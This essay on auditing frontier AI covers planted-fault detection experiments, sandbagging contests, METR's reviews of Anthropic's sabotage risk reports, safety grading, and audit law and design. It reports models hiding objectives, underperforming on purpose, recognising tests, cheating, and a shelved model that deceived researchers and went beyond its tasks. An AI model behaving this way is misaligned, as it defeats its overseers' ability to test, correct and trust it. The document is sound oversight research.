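A model can detect that it is being tested from an experienced examiner's questions, just as it can from a benchmark's. If human examiners have an advantage, it is that they can look beyond the model's answers, for instance at its internal activity.

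## What expert investigators have found in AI models and companies

Looking beyond a model's answers helps only if examiners can find what is wrong with the model. Researchers have tested whether they can by hiding a fault in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to search for it. Because the researchers know what the fault is, they can measure how often investigators are right as well as how often they agree, which is all that paired inspections of schools and nursing homes could show.

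### A planted objective

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second AI model that scores its answers. In a 2025 experiment, Marks and co-authors taught a language model 52 false claims about which answers reward models score highly. One, described in *Diff Mining* (2026), was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. The language model's objective was to exploit these supposed biases, and the researchers trained it not to reveal this.

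Four teams of investigators then examined the model without knowing its objective. Between them, they used behavioural tests, interpretability tools (which analyse a model's internal activity) and searches of its training data, according to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Three of the teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The team that failed had no access to the training data, and Google DeepMind writes that success relied heavily on such access.

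A single failure is weak evidence, since that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The training data may also have made the search unusually easy. Sheshadri and colleagues, who reused the training technique, describe it as training a model on documents about a behaviour instead of examples of it. Investigators who search such data can find a written description of the fault, but training data would rarely describe a fault that arose by accident.

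Investigators may not always need the training data. *Diff Mining* compares the words a model predicts before and after extra training. On a public copy of the experiment, this picked out words related to at least a third of the 52 false beliefs. On Spanish text, for example, it picked out words for colours, and one of the false beliefs was that reward models prefer Spanish answers that mention a colour. If a company refused to show an AI inspector its training data, the inspector could ask for an earlier version of the model instead.

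### AI agents as investigators

People who have found the answer can't search for it again, so human experiments of this kind produce few results, whereas AI agents can start afresh each time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent working alone on the Marks experiment found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Even that may overstate the agents' ability, because the researchers had developed the agent on the same problem. Another of their agents found seven of ten planted behaviours in other models, but it left people with many suspicious transcripts to read.

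Sheshadri and colleagues ran a larger test. They trained 56 models, using four combinations of training methods to plant each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses about the planted behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
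|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation with the model | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus a second AI that writes many passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |

More access did not always help. Some tools produced useful evidence that the agent ignored, misread or could not separate from noise. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic has since replaced, so newer agents would probably do better.

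Petri came closest to a fixed test because it started from 106 standard instructions. In 41 of 64 attempts, the agent with Petri's transcripts noticed that a model deferred too much to users, compared with 17 using ordinary conversation. It detected a planted behaviour concerning animal welfare in only 37 attempts, compared with 60 using ordinary conversation. Each method found faults that the other often missed, which suggests using both fixed tests and free questioning.

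The success rate also depended on how the models had learned their faults and how they had been trained to conceal them. The best tool identified about 87 per cent of the faults in models that had learned them from documents and had the weaker of two kinds of concealment training. In models that had learned them from examples and had the stronger kind, it did hardly better than conversation. A regulator therefore can't apply a single detection rate from these experiments to every model.

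### Models that hide what they can do

A model might also do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest organised by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three performed normally. A second team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging.

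After 160 person-hours, the investigators had classified only one of the five models correctly. They had missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly accused all three honest ones. They then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, but still classified only two correctly, one fewer than if they had called every model honest.

The investigators mistook harmless oddities that their opponents had given some models, such as a fondness for double negatives, for signs of deception. People who read transcripts freely can notice things that a benchmark doesn't record, but they can also read too much into what they notice. The investigators also used probes to look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. These were better at spotting an underperforming model but also raised false alarms.

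Training the models worked better than reading. After training on one correct answer to a test question, the underperforming models recovered their full ability. The honest models sometimes improved too, so the investigators couldn't treat improvement as proof of sandbagging. But a regulator assessing how dangerous a model is may not need that proof. It could train the model briefly on the test and then score it, whatever the reason for its earlier result.

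Taylor and colleagues warn that models locked with a password may be easier to restore than ones that underperform for reasons of their own. But their contest was unusually hard in one way, because the opposing team built models to fool investigators, as a dishonest company might. Only one team investigated, so a general detection rate can't be estimated from the contest.

### METR's reviews of company reports

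Investigators at a real company don't know whether there is anything to find, and they often depend on the company for evidence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that most outside assessments of AI use only public information and products. When a company shares more, it can strongly influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication.

METR has reviewed several of the reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. The earliest, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), came out with an internal review and METR's. METR (2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was low, but thought the model could in theory be reasoning in harmful ways that the tests would not make obvious.

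METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic showed the reviewers five passages it had removed from the public version of the report, gave them a draft of its internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests. METR thought the model might recognise those tests, and METR's own tests had caught the model cheating.

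The reviewers also examined a staff survey, which was Anthropic's main basis for its view that the model could not replace a junior researcher within three months, even with better tools. In the final count, none of the 16 people surveyed thought it could, so a threshold based on that count would have treated the result as unanimous. But three had originally called this likely and two had thought it was already possible. All five changed their answers after a follow-up, and METR suspected that being questioned again might have put pressure on them.

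Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft review, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR (2026) published both versions of its review and recommended the earlier one, so readers can see what the company changed. The revisions improved the argument, but they aren't evidence that the model became safer. A company could fall into ritualism by rewriting its reports until reviewers stop objecting. METR also made practical recommendations, such as monitoring nearly all staff use of Anthropic's coding tool instead of 10 per cent of it.

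METR (2026) was more critical of a section about AI that automates research. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a no, and that the report's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and the absence of reports of such automation supported that view. An auditor who could only check the company's evidence might have rejected a conclusion that was probably right.

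Such reviewers need independence as well as access. Anthropic could have vetoed the Opus 4.6 review, although the only change it obtained was a vaguer description of how it had trained the model. In October it had the same power over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who worked only from the company's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. That access makes METR more like the school managers in Pakistan, who knew their teachers well, than like an inspector on a two-day visit.

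METR has also formed judgements without starting from a company's own argument. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start running on their own without people knowing. That conclusion depended partly on how the companies used and monitored their models, so no benchmark score alone could have led to it.

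Readers have to take some of this on trust, because METR resolved several of its questions about Opus 4.6 through private messages. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Reviewers could partly answer this objection by publishing their reasons and saying which conclusions depend on secret evidence, as METR tries to do, but outsiders still couldn't check that evidence.

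### Grades from a panel

A panel of experts can compare several companies at once. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies twice a year. For the summer edition, the institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from current harms to governance. Seven experts reviewed the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew about. They could weigh the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged their grades in each area, then averaged the six area grades to get an overall grade. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and three companies failed.

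The institute keeps individual grades confidential and publishes only the averages. An A and an F average out to a C, just as two Cs do, so readers can't tell agreement from deep disagreement. This matters when a company is close to a grade boundary. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If five experts graded an area and one had graded OpenAI a full letter higher in it, the company's overall score would have risen by 0.03, enough to keep its C+. The panel had also gained a member, and the institute had added two indicators. The lower grade is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's practices got worse.

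The experts relied mostly on public documents, news reports and benchmark results, and did not visit the companies. The institute concedes that it can't verify what companies say, so a company could raise its grade by publishing a better policy without following it. The experts can partly correct for this by comparing what companies say with what they do, and they criticised leading companies for weakening earlier promises to pause development. A formula that only counted published policies would not account for these weakened promises.

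Companies have not always cooperated. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that five of the nine answered the institute's survey, while Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Answering is one of the indicators, so not answering lowers a company's score. When The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) covered the previous edition, Google DeepMind promised to keep improving safety as its models advanced, and xAI sent what seemed to be an automated reply, "Legacy media lies". An inspectorate with legal powers could demand answers, but companies would then have more reason to shape them.

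### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

A company's own assessment can have larger consequences than an outsider's grade. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model had disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks (summarised in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

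OpenAI did have formal thresholds. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use, and OpenAI strengthened its alignment thresholds after the incident involving Hugging Face. The public record doesn't show whether GPT-6.1 Astra missed a set figure or people read the test results and decided they weren't good enough. Thresholds and human judgement probably both played a part, since people must decide where to set a threshold and whether a test of deception means what it seems to.

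The case suggests that a company will sometimes hold back a model that narrowly fails its own standard. Gangwar reports that OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, so a benchmark of that ability might have supported releasing it. But outsiders can't tell how firm the standard was. OpenAI could make that clearer by publishing its thresholds before testing a model and the results afterwards.

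People can disagree about whether a model has crossed a published threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Can an audit establish honesty?

The human substitution test is a thought experiment about whether such an assessment would still work if the AI were a capable person who had private aims and knew that someone might be checking. An exam can show whether a translator knows French, because the translator wants to do well. An employer learns less from reviewing an employee's work if the employee knows which work the employer will read. To stop theft, companies install cameras, require two signatures and audit the accounts instead of relying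 on honesty exams. Countries likewise limit their leaders' powers instead of testing whether they can be trusted with them.

The objection is that an AI capable of behaving well whenever it might be observed, as a person can, could pass any test of its honesty. It wouldn't need to resemble a person in other ways or know exactly when it was being tested.

People can come to trust each other without constant checks, as when a supervisor stops checking a student's results after years of honest work. But a new AI model has no such history, and its predecessor's record may be a poor guide if the company has changed the training.

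A stronger reply is that investigators can do things to a model that they can't do to a person. They can examine its internal activity, reset it and repeat a test with one detail changed, or train it to reveal an ability. In the tests with planted faults, these methods sometimes worked, but investigators often failed, even with models much less capable than today's best.

An imperfect audit can still be informative. Suppose a fraction p of models have a hidden fault, and an audit finds a fraction d of those faults and never raises a false alarm. The chance that a model has a fault despite passing is

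p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + 1 − p].

If one model in ten has a fault, passing an audit that detects 58 per cent of faults reduces the chance that a model has one from 10 to about 4.5 per cent. Passing an audit that detects 13 per cent reduces it only to 8.8 per cent. Neither result proves that a model is honest, and real detection rates may fall as models get better at hiding. The objection to relying on an audit alone is therefore right, but inspectors can also check whether a company has safeguards such as monitoring and limits on what a model can access.

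### Natural faults and second opinions

Nearly all the known detection rates come from planted faults. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can vary greatly with the training used to plant a behaviour, and that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours would help with natural ones. Researchers could test this with faults discovered only after a model's release. They could give the original version to investigators who hadn't heard about the fault and see how many found it. The sample would include only faults that somebody eventually noticed, but researchers wouldn't have designed them.

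There is even less evidence on how often auditors agree. The pilot report on Claude Opus 4 had two reviews, but Anthropic's own staff wrote one of them, and one pair of reviews isn't enough to calculate a rate of agreement. The Future of Life Institute already has several experts' grades for the same companies, so it could publish how much the grades vary without naming anyone. For audits of models, two outside teams would have to examine the same models separately and record their verdicts before conferring, as the Australian nursing-home inspectors did. If researchers also ran a standard set of benchmarks on those models, they could compare how many known faults the teams missed with how many the benchmarks missed.

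## How inspection could be built into AI oversight

Illinois will be the first American state to require annual independent audits of the largest AI developers, starting in January 2028. Developers have mostly chosen whether to let auditors in, so regulators have little settled practice to undo.

### What laws and agreements require

The governor of Illinois signed the law on 6 July 2026. It covers advanced-model developers that earned more than $500 million the year before, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It sets detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York have similar laws but do not require audits.

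Illinois seems to want auditors to use professional judgement rather than a score. Its law requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. But Brundage and colleagues point out that AI has no universally accepted auditing criteria, so somebody will have to write them before 2028. Auditors will check whether companies comply with their own published safety frameworks, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). A company could therefore make its audit easier by promising less in its framework, much as one American nursing home set its residents goals that were easy to meet.

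Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI must undergo independent external evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. Signatories that comply are presumed to meet the EU's AI Act. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that many developers had signed, though Meta and Chinese companies had not. By their description, the evaluations could consist of test scores, expert examination or both. The AI Act itself requires assessments of high-risk systems, some by outside bodies. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the Act's requirements for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

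New York City has the law closest to metric scoring. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, explain that an independent auditor must test automated hiring tools for bias every year, and that a summary must be public. If a tool selects 30 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men, the ratio of the two rates is 0.6. Anyone can check such a figure, but it doesn't show whether the tool chooses good employees.

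California relies mainly on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. It argues that the state must strengthen its capacity for evaluation. In September 2026 California passed two laws to help with this. One creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The other sets requirements for independent verification organisations but is voluntary, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. A new bill would go much further by placing outside auditors inside major AI companies, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026).

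Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have also agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The agreement is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the audits (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract.

### What inspectors should be able to see

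*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, is a detailed plan for audits of this kind. Independent experts would use non-public information to verify companies' safety claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, which might gain work if governments adopted the plan.

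The plan calls for audits of whole companies, because even an accurate verdict on one model can be misleading. A company might be running a riskier model internally, or might loosen a safety filter after the audit. A model that is harmless in conversation may become dangerous once the company connects it to other software. A benchmark run on the public model would not detect any of these problems.

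Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels". Each level gives auditors more access than the one before, so they have to take less on trust.

| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, its written reasoning and some private information about it | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
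| 2, moderate | Months | Also internal safety documents, some training data, and staff in several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | The internals of every model, and any process or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, computer hardware, and sites visited at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

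At the first level, auditors largely believe what the company tells them. At the second, they rerun some of its tests and interview staff to check whether the company follows its policies. The fourth is for cases where one side assumes the other will cheat, such as an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. The plan recommends the first level for all advanced AI, and soon the second for the leading companies. It counts METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report among the first level 1 audits and considers the two highest levels not yet feasible.

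Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should at least have black-box access, which means being able to send a system questions and study its answers. This reveals few trade secrets, and the same test works on differently built systems. They accept that black-box access can't show whether a developer follows good practice, and that some audits need more access.

A sensible law would guarantee inspectors black-box access to every version of a model, including those a company uses only internally, and let them demand deeper access when they can say what they want to find out. The experiments with planted faults support deeper access, since the one team that failed to find a model's hidden objective had not seen the model's training data. But some extra tools made the AI investigators in *AuditBench* less successful, so inspectors also need time to learn how to use their tools.

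The main objection is that anyone who can copy a model's parameters could leak them. Companies could reduce this risk by having inspectors work on company premises or on monitored computers, though this would slow the work. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. Without such a rule, a company with something to hide would be better off refusing access.

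### Who appoints and pays inspectors

Illinois requires developers to retain their own auditors (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Gujarat's old system was similar, and auditors there became more honest after a reform that included random assignment and central payment. An AI regulator could likewise assign inspectors from an approved pool and pay them from a levy on developers.

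Financial auditing also shows the danger of auditors depending on their clients for income. Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and another $27 million for consulting. Brundage and colleagues think auditors' fees should never depend on what they find, but recognise that an auditor may still fear losing the next contract. They discuss having insurers, regulators or an industry fund pay auditors, but don't choose between them because there is little evidence on which works best. Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate assessments, but only of losses they would have to cover.

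The levy need not be large, since annual level 2 audits of nine companies would cost $9 million at $1 million each. Finding enough people to do the audits is harder. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of advanced AI, and many experts own shares in the companies. As a compromise, they would let people with shares in a company advise on its audit if they disclose their holdings, but not lead the audit. Random assignment from a pool of three firms would also offer limited protection, since each firm could expect to be assigned the same company again soon.

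A government inspectorate would not need to please clients. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine audit systems, mostly American, in fields such as aviation, nuclear security and finance. Public bodies did more of the auditing where failures could badly harm outsiders, risks were uncertain, information was sensitive and companies' claims were expensive to check. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that require access to a model's internals, and that private firms handle most black-box tests and audits of management and security, under public supervision. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff, funded by taxes and industry fees.

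Brundage and colleagues would leave most auditing to private firms under public supervision, although they think level 4 audits would probably need government involvement. They argue that governments struggle to match private salaries and keep up with the technology, and that giving one institution so much power over AI is unwise. Stein and colleagues did not measure how well the nine systems worked, so their comparison can't show whether public or private auditing works better. Either plan would allow a public body to choose the inspectors, which matters more for gaming than whether the inspectors are civil servants.

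An earlier survey, *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), paid more attention to people outside any official system. It compared audit systems by their scope, the auditors' independence, their legal privileges, their professional standards and what happens after the audit. Every system surveyed gave auditors some way to obtain confidential information, whereas outsiders examining AI often struggled to get access. The survey also describes how the American standards agency NIST tested facial recognition systems for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. NIST began to do so after independent researchers drew attention to the problem, and found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. A regulator should therefore allow academics and journalists to run their own tests, and should have to respond to what they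 find.

### What companies should know beforehand

A regulator can publish its standards and its rule for reaching a verdict, but wait until shortly before each inspection to have software select the test questions, records and staff to be examined. Companies would then know what the regulator expected of them without knowing what it was about to check.

The regulator could announce the dates of interviews, so that the right people are available, but run live tests and collect records without warning. The Danish hospital trial found no clear benefit from surprise inspections, but those hospitals had little to lose, unlike leading AI companies.

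Brundage and colleagues treat Goodhart's law as one of the main threats to AI auditing. Companies will do what the rules measure and neglect safety itself if the rules are too rigid, and will look for lenient auditors if they are too loose. The paper proposes keeping the general goals fixed and updating the methods as AI changes. Requirements for evidence would be standard, but auditors would have room to judge what the evidence means. Companies would also promise not to look at, keep or train on the test questions. Auditors could hide distinctive text among the questions, and if a model later reproduced it, they would know the company had trained on the questions.

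These precautions mainly address leaked questions. They would not stop a company from training for the general type of test, or a model from recognising that it is being tested. Professional judgement does not fully prevent gaming either. Financial auditors already combine standards with judgement, yet Brundage and colleagues concede that auditors have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud.

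If the regulator uses new tests for every inspection, it must keep writing questions. To keep results comparable, it could also give every company a small common set, and treat an unusually large gap between a company's results on the common and new questions as a reason to investigate. Secret tests are fair if the standards are public, just as it is fair to give students the syllabus but not the exam questions, though companies may still object.

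### Combining scores with judgement

Using scores to decide where inspectors should look takes little effort. A regulator could run automated tests on every model and send inspectors when a result crosses a published threshold, as the American nuclear regulator does with its action matrix. It should also inspect some companies or models at random, because uniformly good results can hide neglect. Inspectors would rate each area separately before forming an overall view, as in structured judgement. They could then lower the grade that the scores produced if they gave written reasons, but they could not raise it.

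Suppose a regulator tests 100 AI systems, ten of which have a serious fault. Six of the faulty systems and nine sound ones get low scores. Inspectors examine all 15 and miss 30 per cent of the faults. If a clean inspection could cancel a low score, about two faulty systems would be cleared. The one-way rule would keep all six blocked, but it would also block the nine sound systems. The four faulty systems with good scores would be cleared under either rule unless a random inspection caught them.

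A company blocked by a misleading score needs a remedy that doesn't depend on winning over an inspector. The company could retake the test with new questions and a limit on the number of attempts. If the test itself is faulty, the regulator could correct it and rescore every company.

Companies have reason to press inspectors only for higher grades, so pressure is most likely to distort the result when inspectors raise a grade. The rule prevents this, but it also stops inspectors from raising a grade when they might be right to, and they may complain that it shows little faith in them. The rule makes more sense for deciding whether a dangerous model may be released than for ranking companies, where an unfairly low grade is as misleading as an unfairly high one.

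### Training, rotating and checking inspectors

Brundage and colleagues propose a system of accreditation, with a basic qualification and additional ones in subjects such as cybersecurity. Academic researchers could train as part-time auditors, which would enlarge the pool more quickly. Inspectors with the same qualification may still apply a standard differently, so all of them should regularly judge the same practice cases, including some with planted faults. The regulator could then measure how often they agree and how often they are right.

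Rotating inspectors limits the friendships and hopes of future work that can make them lenient. The EU's Digital Services Act, which requires annual audits of the largest online platforms, bars auditors from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row, as Cen and Alur note. Ten years would be too long for an industry changing as fast as AI. But frequent rotation wastes what inspectors have learned about a company, and the trial in Pakistani schools suggests that judges who know the people they assess well can be useful. An inspectorate could keep one inspector inside a company for perhaps two years and have someone from outside lead the annual verdict. Inspectors should also wait before taking a job at a company they have examined.

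Brundage and colleagues also call for a body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accountants in the United States. It could set standards, inspect auditors' work and withdraw their accreditation. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the body look into having a second auditor repeat an audit with equivalent access. They also want companies, insurers and others to fund public reports on how good audits are, including whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

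Giving auditors the same evidence shows whether they interpret it alike. Having a second team repeat an audit is more informative because it also shows whether the teams find the same evidence, but there are few AI companies to try this on. If two teams agreed on eight companies out of nine, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 52 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. The small number of companies is another reason to use practice cases.

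### What a second inspector adds

Suppose each of two inspectors misses a certain kind of fault 30 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it in 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent, of cases. If they always make the same mistakes, both miss it 30 per cent of the time and the second inspector adds nothing. In general, the chance that both miss it is

p² + ρp(1 − p),

where p is each inspector's chance of missing the fault and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. A correlation of 0.5 gives 19.5 per cent, which means that the second inspector prevents only half as many misses as an independent one would.

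Comparing two inspectors' lists can also give an estimate of how many faults both have missed, much as ecologists estimate an animal population by catching two samples. If each inspector finds 70 faults and 49 appear on both lists, the second inspector has found 70 per cent of the first one's faults. If the second also found 70 per cent of all the faults, there are 100 in total. The two lists contain 91 different faults, so about nine remain. But if the inspectors tend to miss the same kinds of fault, they may both find the same 70. The estimated total would then be 70, and they would appear to have found everything when 30 faults remain.

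An inspectorate should therefore make the two inspections as different as it can. It could send people with different training on different days, and start one inspection with the model and the other with the company's records. The inspectors should record their verdicts before talking to each other. The main drawback is the extra labour, so a regulator might reserve double inspections for the most dangerous models and a random sample of the rest.

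Adding a second inspector also creates more false alarms. If each inspector wrongly reports a fault in 10 per cent of sound systems, and their mistakes are unrelated, at least one will do so in 19 per cent. The regulator can limit the harm by re-examining a system before failing it when only one inspector reports a fault.

### Appeals

Companies should be able to correct factual mistakes before a verdict becomes final. Brundage and colleagues propose recording a company's objections, showing how the auditors answered them and sending unresolved disputes to arbitration. The regulator could also publish the draft verdict alongside the final one, as METR did with its review of Claude Opus 4.6.

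If the company still disagrees, a different inspector could examine the disputed point without knowing the first verdict. This would take time, and a company might appeal just to delay bad news. The regulator could keep any restriction on a dangerous model in place until the appeal was over.

Companies appeal only against verdicts they dislike, so even a perfect appeals process would correct only the verdicts that are too harsh. Inspectors who dislike being overruled would learn to be lenient. Employees and outside researchers should therefore be able to challenge favourable verdicts, and the regulator should review some of those verdicts at random.

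Some disputes are about standards rather than facts. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes a dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that the software wrongly flagged Black and white defendants at different rates. The developer replied that it met a different definition of fairness, under which a given score should mean the same risk for both groups. Re-examining the data could not have settled which definition to use. A regulator has to choose such standards publicly before it inspects anyone, and an appeals panel should not change them for a single company.

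### Models that change faster than inspections

A level 2 audit takes months, and a company that released a new version of its model every six weeks would release two or three during a four-month audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking each part of a company as often as it changes. Auditors would examine the company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, and review major decisions when there was a new release or serious incident. Software would continuously monitor the model for changes. Auditors would list the conditions on which each verdict depended, such as the model version and its safety settings, and the verdict would lapse if one of them changed significantly.

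Deciding which changes are significant is difficult. Inspectors would never catch up if every small update cancelled a verdict, but exempting small updates would let a company make a large change in many small steps. A regulator could set limits on both the size of a single change and the total change since the last inspection. Companies could still dispute how to measure a change.

Vadlamani and colleagues argue that auditors should keep estimating how likely a system is to break its safety limits after release. Such estimates need a lot of data. If an auditor checked 1,000 randomly chosen conversations and found no violations, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a service with a million conversations a day would have 3,000 violations daily. Software can read far more conversations than people can, but somebody first has to define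 a violation precisely enough for the software to recognise one.

AI inspectors could do much of this work, though Vadlamani and colleagues ask who would audit them. A model may overlook the same faults as the model it examines, particularly if one company trained both on similar data. Many copies of one model are also not equivalent to many independent inspectors. In the earlier experiment with a planted objective, a single AI agent succeeded in 13 per cent of attempts. Pooling many agents raised this to 42 per cent, which four independent attempts would have matched. The agents may have shared blind spots, although the researchers may also have lost useful findings when they combined the results.

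A regulator could make AI inspectors less likely to miss the same faults by using inspectors from several developers and keeping the examined company's own models out of the final decision. It could also plant known faults in test models to measure how often each AI inspector missed them and whether different inspectors missed the same ones. People would still need to examine a random sample of the models and conversations that the AI inspectors had cleared, because a fault that all of them overlooked would not appear in their reports.
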